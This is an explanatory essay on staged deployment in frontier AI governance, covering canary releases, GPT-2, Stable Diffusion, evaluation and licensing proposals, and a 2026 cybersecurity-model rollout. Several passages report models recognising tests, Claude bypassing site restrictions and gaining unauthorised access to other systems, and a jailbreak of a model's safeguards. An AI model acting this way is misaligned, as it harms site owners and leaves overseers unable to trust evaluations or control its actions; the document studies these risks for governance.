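# Staged Deployment as a Recommendation in Frontier AI Governance

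## What is staged deployment, and how did it become advice for AI companies?

Staged deployment is the practice of releasing a new AI model to a few users at first, or with limited capabilities, and widening access as evidence of its safety accumulates. The advice mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer might open a model to a few dozen outside organisations, then to paying customers, then to everyone, and would stop or reverse the rollout if an early group encountered something dangerous. The idea comes from software engineering. The first well-known AI case, OpenAI's release of the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, had a similar name but worked differently, and the two practices are still easy to confuse.

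### Canary releases in software

Programmers call their version a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame the birds first. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of engineering guidance, defines the practice as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and an evaluation of it. Engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version (the canary) and leave the rest on the old one (the control). They pause and roll back if the canary's error rate is much higher than the control's, and continue the rollout if the rates are similar. They use live traffic because no test environment matches the real one exactly, so some faults always get past earlier tests.

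The guidance gives the example of a new version with a bug that makes 20% of requests fail. If engineers install it everywhere at once, 20% of all requests fail until they fix it. If they send only 5% of traffic to the new version, called the canary, the overall failure rate is 20% of 5%, or 1%. They can still see the bug clearly because they count errors separately for each version, and nearly all the errors come from the canary.

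Running a canary well depends largely on choosing what to measure and for how long. Google suggests perhaps a dozen measures at most, and prefers those that track what users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses, over internal ones such as processor load. The trial also has to resemble normal use, because a canary that runs only at a quiet hour will miss faults that appear under heavy load. Google's automated comparison tool, described in ACM Queue (2018), checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy in absolute terms. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

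### GPT-2 and the staged release of weights

A developer's control over an AI model depends on whether users receive its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. If anyone may download them, the model is called open-weight. The main alternative is API access, in which users send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can restrict or withdraw access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the broader idea its name. Under structured access, people interact with a model at arm's length, and the developer limits what they can do with it and prevents them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

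On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), but published only a version about 8% of that size. It held back the larger models, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried that people would use such models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

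Three months later, in May, OpenAI moved from withholding the full model to what it called a "staged release", gradually publishing a family of models of increasing size, as MIT Technology Review recounted. OpenAI paused between releases so that people could study each model and see the effects of its release before the next one came out.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did alongside |
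| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Withheld the larger models, training data and training code |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Gave the two larger models to selected partners; published sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Published a technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
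| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting the full model's text |

OpenAI had no fixed test for when to release the next larger model. For the May release, the factors it listed included how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others would build something similar, any sign of misuse, and demand for beneficial uses. It judged that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and that many other developers could already build one like it.

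By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of people in one cohort judged GPT-2's synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. OpenAI planned to publish the full model, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change that plan.

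In November OpenAI reported that people gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and it took this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own material) to produce propaganda. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

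It is debatable how much this supports staging. Most of the findings came from partners or OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI could have had them without publishing the smaller models. Only the finding of no misuse depended on watching the public, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. By November, other developers had released larger language models, so holding back the last version would have protected little. OpenAI said it finished the sequence to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The case shows that a developer can keep to such a plan for nine months, but it is little evidence that the plan prevented any harm.

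Other developers still took up the idea. In 2019, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adopted a similar approach, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a wide-ranging report on large general-purpose models, recommended outside audits during a staged release, with a neutral party choosing who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

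### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022 was less orderly. The company planned to offer the model on hosted servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Solaiman concluded that developers have to guard against leaks during a staged release.

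The early stage also went beyond hosted access. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a test with more than 10,000 users, who were making 1.7 million images a day, and then a "first stage" of release in which approved researchers could obtain the weights. The model ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 gigabytes of memory, so a great many people could immediately use a leaked copy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, concerns users of the forum 4chan who reportedly made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model before the official release. The AI news outlet ActuIA noted that users could switch off the classifier Stability AI had included to block unwanted images.

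Stability AI already intended to publish the weights soon, so the leak only made them public earlier. The lesson for later policy is that once several hundred or several thousand people hold a file, the developer no longer controls when the next stage begins. Solaiman made the same point about restricted downloads in general, noting that researchers share files within their circles and that the developer cannot fully monitor where copies go.

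### From model sizes to levels of access

By then the leading companies had mostly stopped publishing their best models. Solaiman charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed or limited access became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' more powerful language models. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API that at first only let users send and receive text. It offered its image generator, DALL·E 2, through the company's own interface for seven months before adding an API.

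This made new kinds of stages possible. A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them, so the only cautious way to begin is with a weaker model. If it keeps the weights, it can give a few people the full model straight away and add more users later. It can also introduce capabilities gradually. For example, it might first offer plain conversation, then connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, then let customers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is a sensitive step because further training can remove safeguards.

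The older practice is best called staged release of weights and the newer one staged deployment, but many writers use "staged release" for both. Used this loosely, the term means roughly that a developer starts with limited access and uses that period to find and fix problems. It doesn't specify how many stages there should be, how long each should last or what would justify the next. Solaiman still described staged release as running over a predetermined amount of time. Committing to a schedule is different from committing to widen access as evidence accumulates, since the evidence might never arrive. In 2019, OpenAI also shared its larger models with chosen partners, which it treated as a separate mechanism from staged release. That sharing looks more like today's staged deployment than its staged release did.

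Structured access overlaps with staged deployment, but it refers to the controls on a model at a given moment, which a developer could leave unchanged for years. In staged deployment, the developer loosens those controls over time.

### A stock recommendation by 2023

In July 2023, three researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) advised developers to try models first with "relatively small and trusted groups of users" before offering them more widely. They reasoned that this makes an unforeseen weakness less likely to be exploited by bad actors or to cause harm at scale. They paired staging with API access, which lets a developer check who its customers are, watch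 for misuse and restrict the model if problems emerge. They also wanted the federal government to make such practices a condition of its contracts with AI companies. The submission gives their personal views, as CNAS takes no institutional positions.

A survey from the same spring gives a better idea of how widely specialists shared the view. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 replied. The term referred to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. One statement was that "AGI labs should deploy powerful models in stages", starting with few applications and fewer users and scaling up "as confidence in the model's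 safety increases".

Of the 51 respondents, 25 (49.0%) strongly agreed and 22 (43.1%) somewhat agreed, for a total of 92.2%. Two were neutral and two strongly disagreed. The mean response was 1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2, and average support was similar among respondents from the companies, academia and civil society.

These numbers are high, as were those for nearly every practice in the survey. Across all 50 practices, the average share in agreement was 85.2% and the mean score was 1.39, so staged deployment had more agreement than average but a slightly lower mean score. It ranked 34th by mean score, while risk assessment before deployment ranked first, with 92.2% strongly agreeing. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their statements about deployment were too general, since the right strategy depends on context. They had also chosen people with a record in AI safety and governance,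 about half of whom worked at the companies in question. The result is good evidence that staging was conventional wisdom in that circle by 2023, but the item named no stages and no test for passing between them, so it is poor evidence of agreement on any particular version.

### Where the software comparison is weak

The comparison with canary releases works well for everyday faults. If a new model refuses harmless requests or crashes a customer's application, a small trial will show it. But the policy case for staging is based on rare, severe harms.

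The bug in Google's example hit one request in five, so a few dozen requests would expose it. If instead one conversation in ten million gave somebody decisive help with a serious attack, a trial of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing no cases. A billion conversations after full release would produce about a hundred. Even if the developer could recognise every case, a million conversations without one would rule out only rates above about three in a million, with 95% confidence.

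The choice of early users makes this worse. Engineers want the canary's traffic to resemble all traffic, but trusted users differ from the public most in how likely they are to misuse the model, because a developer picks them partly for being unlikely to do so. They may be very good at finding weaknesses on purpose, but the developer can learn little from their ordinary use about what criminals will try.

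AI companies also have no equivalent of the error count. A failed web request shows up immediately on the company's own servers, but a fraud or cyberattack happens elsewhere, perhaps months later, and may never be traced to a model. Comparing a new model with the previous version can also be misleading. The new model might give forbidden answers just as often and still be more dangerous because its answers are better.

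A canary release also requires the ability to roll back, which depends on how users access the model. With an API, a developer can withdraw a model or a feature within hours, although it cannot retrieve what users have already learned or made. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot roll back the release. Fist and colleagues warned that a model becomes very hard to track once people can download it, and that users can fine-tune it at little cost to bring out dangerous abilities. Any stage meant to catch a severe problem in an open-weight model therefore has to come before the weights are published.

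## How is releasing a model in stages supposed to reduce risk?

A small trial can easily miss rare, severe harms, so the researchers who worked out staged deployment in detail made the trial part of a longer process that starts with tests before release and continues for as long as people use the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes such a process. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The paper uses "extreme risks" to mean harms such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption to society.

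### From tests to wider access

The process begins with two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in software. An alignment evaluation checks whether the model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, for example by seeking power or resisting shutdown. The developer's staff run these tests, outside researchers get access to run their own, and ideally an independent auditor gives a judgement. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

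The developer then uses the results in a deployment risk assessment to judge whether the model is safe to deploy at all and what safeguards it would need. This assessment is a gate, meaning that deployment cannot continue until someone decides that a condition is met. If the results are worrying, the assessors can recommend against release or ask for a more restricted one. Because good testing takes time, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period. They also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a firm launch date.

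A model that passes testing goes to a small number of users. The developer monitors what they ask and what the model answers, collects reports of incidents, and writes new evaluations from what it learns. Testers cannot think of everything users will try. For example, GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that getting a model to write out its intermediate steps could greatly improve its performance. As evidence of safety accumulates, the developer widens access. Before a significant update, such as further training or a connection to new tools, it tests the model again, and a large enough change could require repeating the whole process. The developer may tighten the restrictions or withdraw the model at any point.

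A developer can change more than the number of users between stages. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine variables in an appendix. The variables in the table below are theirs, but most of the early and later settings are illustrative.

| Variable | Possible early stage | Possible later stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | A few dozen organisations with a daily cap | Millions of users and many applications |
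| Use restrictions | No high-stakes uses | Few prohibited uses |
| Generality | A version specialised for one task | One model for any task |
| Autonomy | Answers single questions | Carries out long chains of actions |
| Tool use | None | Web browsing, running code, controlling robots |
| Depth of access | Text only, some capabilities blocked | All capabilities, including fine-tuning |
| Oversight and moderation | Filters, with staff reviewing most outputs | Filters, with staff reviewing a sample |
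| Global planning | Handles each user separately | Can plan across many users' interactions |
| Adjustments to the model | A smaller version, or one with some capabilities trained out | The full model |

OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 mainly along the last row. A developer today could use any of the rows, so an outsider learns very little from the phrase "limited release". Twenty companies running a highly autonomous model with web access might create more risk than a million people chatting to the same model without tools. Evidence from one setting also doesn't carry over well to another. A million uneventful conversations are weak evidence of how a model will behave when it can spend hours working on a company's servers.

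### Matching the rules to the risk

Shevlane and colleagues did not specify how much evidence should buy how much access. A few weeks later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, went further and gave an example of how a regulator might tie each level of assessed risk to a rule. (They also discussed licensing.)

| Assessed risk | Example | Deployment rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
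| No severe risk, even allowing for later enhancements | A chatbot that can answer simple school biology questions | No extra restrictions under frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that can digest scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch closely, for perhaps 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help design vaccines but could also, without safeguards, predict pathogens that evade them | Deploy with strong safeguards, such as identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and bans on some uses |
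| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not deploy; guard against theft; consider deleting the model |

Staging matters most for the uncertain class. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerges during the monitoring period, the regulator could move the model into the unrestricted class. This treats the lack of such evidence as a sign of safety, which is reasonable only if a year of limited use would have exposed a severe risk.

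Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. Developers should be legally and technically able to roll a model back at short notice, which is a reason not to publish the weights until that seems sufficiently safe. Switching a model off could itself be dangerous if, say, a hospital depended on it for urgent decisions, so Anderljung and colleagues advised against such uses unless there are robust measures to cope with a withdrawal.

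### Evidence, reversibility and time to adapt

These proposals contain three different reasons for staging, and each works under different conditions.

The most familiar reason to release a model in stages is to gather evidence. The developer learns things from early use that it could not learn from testing before release, and uses them to decide whether to expand the release. This works only if the dangerous behaviour occurs during the early stage and somebody notices it.

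Staging can also keep the release reversible. Even if the developer learns nothing from early users, it can still withdraw the model when someone else discovers a problem, and fewer people will have come to depend on it. This works only if the developer has not released the weights and the harm stops when access stops.

The last reason for staged release is to give everyone else time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommended it because it gives society "more time to implement adaptations", meaning ways to reduce the harm a capability does without restricting the capability itself. The paper used the example of criminals who write convincing phishing emails with AI. A company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, or put false documents on its servers so that stolen files are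 less valuable.

Time to adapt is useful even if the developer already knows exactly what its model can do. But people have to use the time, and holding back a capability delays its spread only until other developers catch up. Bernardi and colleagues noted that training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

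The reasons for staged release can also favour different early users. A developer gathering evidence wants users who resemble the eventual public, but one trying to help society adapt should start with the people who defend important systems, who are very unlike that public.

### What a clean trial can establish

Suppose that early users of a hypothetical model have 30,000 independent interactions with it and the developer sees no severe failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^30,000. This is 5% when *p* is about 3/30,000, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. More generally, the 95% upper bound after *n* interactions without a severe failure is about 3/*n*.

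If the public then has 100 million interactions with the model every day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 10,000 severe failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trial cannot show that. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million interactions without a severe failure, or three days of full public use.

The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If its monitoring catches only one in ten, the bound is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000, which would allow 100,000 failures a day. The calculation further assumes that the interactions are independent. 5,000 requests of the same kind from one company provide much less evidence than 5,000 different requests.

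A small stage can't show that a model is safe enough for mass use, but expanding in steps still limits the damage. Suppose a developer expands from a first stage of 30,000 interactions to a second of 300,000. If monitoring catches every failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the first stage would produce about 30 failures in the second. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the worst case is 300, but on average the developer would catch the first failure after about ten had happened, and could stop the release then. If it had opened the model to everyone instead, there might have been 100,000 failures on the first day.

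This argument for staging is good when each failure does limited harm, but much weaker when a single failure could be catastrophic, as with some of the extreme risks Shevlane and colleagues considered. In those cases, the developer has to watch for warning signs that are much more common than the catastrophe itself, such as users trying to get help with a weapon.

### Why early evidence can mislead

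Even a long record of safe use by trusted users is weak evidence of how a model will hold up against attackers, who look for failures on purpose. A prompt that gets past the safeguards might turn up once in ten million ordinary requests, yet work nearly every time for someone who has found it. Developers can hire people to attack the model, and usually do, but what they find depends on their skill and how long they spend.

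A model may also behave well because it is being watched. Shevlane and colleagues listed this among the limits of evaluation, since a model that can recognise a test could deliberately pass it. There is now evidence that models do recognise tests. In its safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic wrote that the model often remarked that it was being tested when a scenario gave it the chance to do something extreme, such as attempting a murder. Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind, and chose not to report them in full.

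Early deployment partly helps with this problem, because users give the model real tasks. But the developer usually monitors early users more closely than later ones, and a model that could tell the difference might behave well only during the early stage. The Haiku result shows that a model can notice a test, but not that it would wait for a wider release before misbehaving.

Shevlane and colleagues also conceded that even a restricted, small-scale deployment could pose extreme risk if the model is capable enough and badly enough aligned. A model that could break out of the computers it runs on might need only one user to give it the opportunity, so the important check on such a model comes before any outside user has access.

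Testing may even have to come before the developer's own staff use the model. Shevlane and colleagues suggested this, especially for models that help to write the developer's code. In an April 2026 risk report on one of its models, Anthropic considered how a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

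Anthropic has since reported some more mundane problems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal. The company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

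Anthropic considered four earlier incidents more serious. In these, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no further cases as severe. If a developer can take seven months to notice a break-in during its own tests, a few weeks of outside use without a detected incident should not reassure it very much.

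### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known recent attempt at staging a dangerous capability began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not release its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 trusted partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found that the model improved on earlier ones.

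The main purpose of this stage was to allow time for adaptation. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser. Fixes came more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, and software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public.

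It is harder to tell how much of this depended on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploiting flaws, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in this area (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months).

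This suggests that the interval did reduce the number of flaws available to attackers, but much of the benefit may have come from the money and attention devoted to the search, since Anthropic could have paid for a similar search with an older model. While defenders were still patching, the restriction kept attackers from using Mythos Preview, which was better at writing exploits, but nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented. The advantage was also temporary. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expected competitors and open-weight models to catch up fairly soon, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

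On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a second stage, with about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The gap between the two launches was 63 days, shorter than the 90 days customarily allowed for fixing a flaw.

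Fable 5 had new classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours trying to bypass the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

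The evidence for releasing the model publicly therefore came mostly from people attacking the safeguards, and little of it could have come from the restricted stage. Glasswing partners were doing the security work that the public version was built to block, so their experience could show what the model was capable of but not whether the classifiers would withstand attacks.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.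 The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. In the company's own tests, even much weaker models could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, the episode is poor evidence that the release was dangerous, though it is still good evidence that a developer can withdraw a model quickly if it has kept the weights. It also shows how disruptive withdrawal is once a model is in general use, since Anthropic put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

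The monitoring periods that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 are long compared with this timetable. A 12-month monitoring period for Mythos Preview would still have been running in June, when Anthropic replaced the model with Mythos 5, and in October, by which time Mythos 5.1 was in use. That month, Anthropic also reorganised access to its models' advanced cybersecurity capabilities into three tiers, which security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. The temporary stage before general release had become a standing system of structured access, in which the public used one version of the model and approved specialists used another.

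## Who decides when a model may move to the next stage?

Developers still usually decide when a model may move to the next stage. Anthropic, for example, decided when to expand Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200, and when to release a model of the same class to the public. The EU expects developers to justify these decisions to a regulator, and a licensing law would let a regulator make them. In 2026 the US government also began to influence who gets early access to new models, without a licensing law.

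Most rules and proposals cover only whether a company may release a model, which is a single yes-or-no decision. Very few also specify what a developer must show before each expansion and who judges the evidence, as a rule requiring stages would have to.

### Companies' own commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nine were American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. By February 2025, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had also joined, bringing the total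 to 20 (MLex, 2025).

The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, and paragraphs II to IV cover what it should contain. Under paragraph II, the company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose the thresholds, gives specific examples, and monitors how close its models are to crossing them. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". Under paragraph III, the company should explain how it will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds.

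Under Paragraph IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may continue to develop and deploy it only if the company assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company therefore sets the threshold, tests the model against it and judges the result.

The commitments never mention staged deployment. A company could release a safe enough model to everyone on the first day and still keep them. The commitments allow thresholds to depend on the deployment context, so a company could, but need not, set a stricter one for public release than for a trial with vetted users.

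*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science doesn't fully explain the low scores. However, the standard is demanding for such a young industry, and a company may act more carefully than its written policy requires.

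Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in the companies' frameworks who has the final decision or a veto. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standard could give the others a reason to lower theirs. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

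These documents now have some legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause would be hard to fine for not pausing.

### Official guidance that suggests stages

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice on how to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Developers can also show that they comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

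Measure 5.1 of the Code requires signatories to use appropriate safety mitigations and gives eight examples. One is "staging the access to the model", which a developer might do by "limiting API access to vetted users", by "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", or by not initially offering the weights for download. This is a good short definition of staged deployment. Staging is only an example, so a signatory could rely on other mitigations, such as filters and training the model to refuse certain requests, if they were adequate for the risk.

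For companies that sign, the binding requirement concerns whether to proceed at all. Under Measure 4.2, they may go ahead only if they determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. They normally judge this using measurable capability tiers they have defined themselves, plus a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. If the risks are not acceptable, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess it again.

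Signatories also have to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must justify the decision, describe how the company made it, and identify the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The Commission may therefore receive the full report three weeks after the model's release, and the Code gives it no role in approving that release.

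The Code comes closer to requiring stages when a developer changes a model that is already on the market. For example, if connecting the model to new tools would materially change what it can do, the developer must complete a new assessment before offering the change. The Code's examples of reasons for a new assessment also include serious incidents and material changes in how people use the model. They do not include a large increase in the number of users, the change that staged deployment mostly concerns.

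The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or order a recall were due to start only a year later. Those powers let the Commission reverse a company's decision after release.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives more detailed advice on staging. These guidelines are voluntary, and this is their second public draft. Objective 5 advises developers to base deployment decisions on how well their safeguards work. If the remaining risk is too high, they should consider whether "a more limited deployment may be more appropriate". They should also consider ways of deploying a model that produce real-world evidence without creating significant risks of misuse.

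An appendix entry in the draft, "Release the model in stages", suggests offering a model through an API to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. It also suggests starting with a limited audience and gradually widening access, for instance by working with cybersecurity professionals first to fix bugs. Anthropic did something very similar with Project Glasswing 15 months later.

Developers still make every decision under the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft advice. The institute asked them to document why they considered the risk adequately managed, but did not specify what evidence would justify releasing a model to the next audience. The draft was partly a response to an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked later that month.

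### Licences for deployment and development

Licensing would give the decision to the government. A developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely. To get and keep the licence, it would have to show that it met a set of safety standards. In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues compared this with medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing, and contrasted it with ordinary enforcement, in which an authority penalises a company after it has broken a rule.

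A deployment licence is a single yes-or-no decision, but it implies two stages, since a developer could run a small trial without a licence. Drug regulation has more stages. Companies test a drug on progressively larger groups of people, and in the US they need the regulator's clearance before the first human trial. The final approval in the licensing proposal is modelled on drug approval, but the proposal doesn't set out equivalent phases, although the paper's risk classes would let a regulator relax the restrictions on a model later.

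Anderljung and colleagues thought that a deployment licence might not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Someone could steal or leak such a model before its release. Developers' own staff and paid testers also use models before release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might use a model to create other products instead of releasing it widely. They therefore suggested a development licence as a possible addition. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

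Anderljung and colleagues compared government oversight of AI development to the US rules for experimental aircraft, whose builders need a special certificate to test them and must fly them under special restrictions. They also mentioned the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, under which most people who possess them must register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. In both cases the government steps in at the research stage because the research itself is risky. This approach suits a model that might cause harm inside the developer's own company, because a deployment licence would come too late to prevent that harm.

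"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) supports licensing only for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. It warns that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. It also recommends that governments invest first in safety standards and tests, keep the requirements up to date, and hire enough experts to avoid depending on the companies for information.

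OpenAI also advocated licensing for powerful models around that time, but governments later moved away from the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found signs of a consensus on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks instead. The debate changed again after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described a "remarkable shift", most visible among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

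### The proposals of 2026

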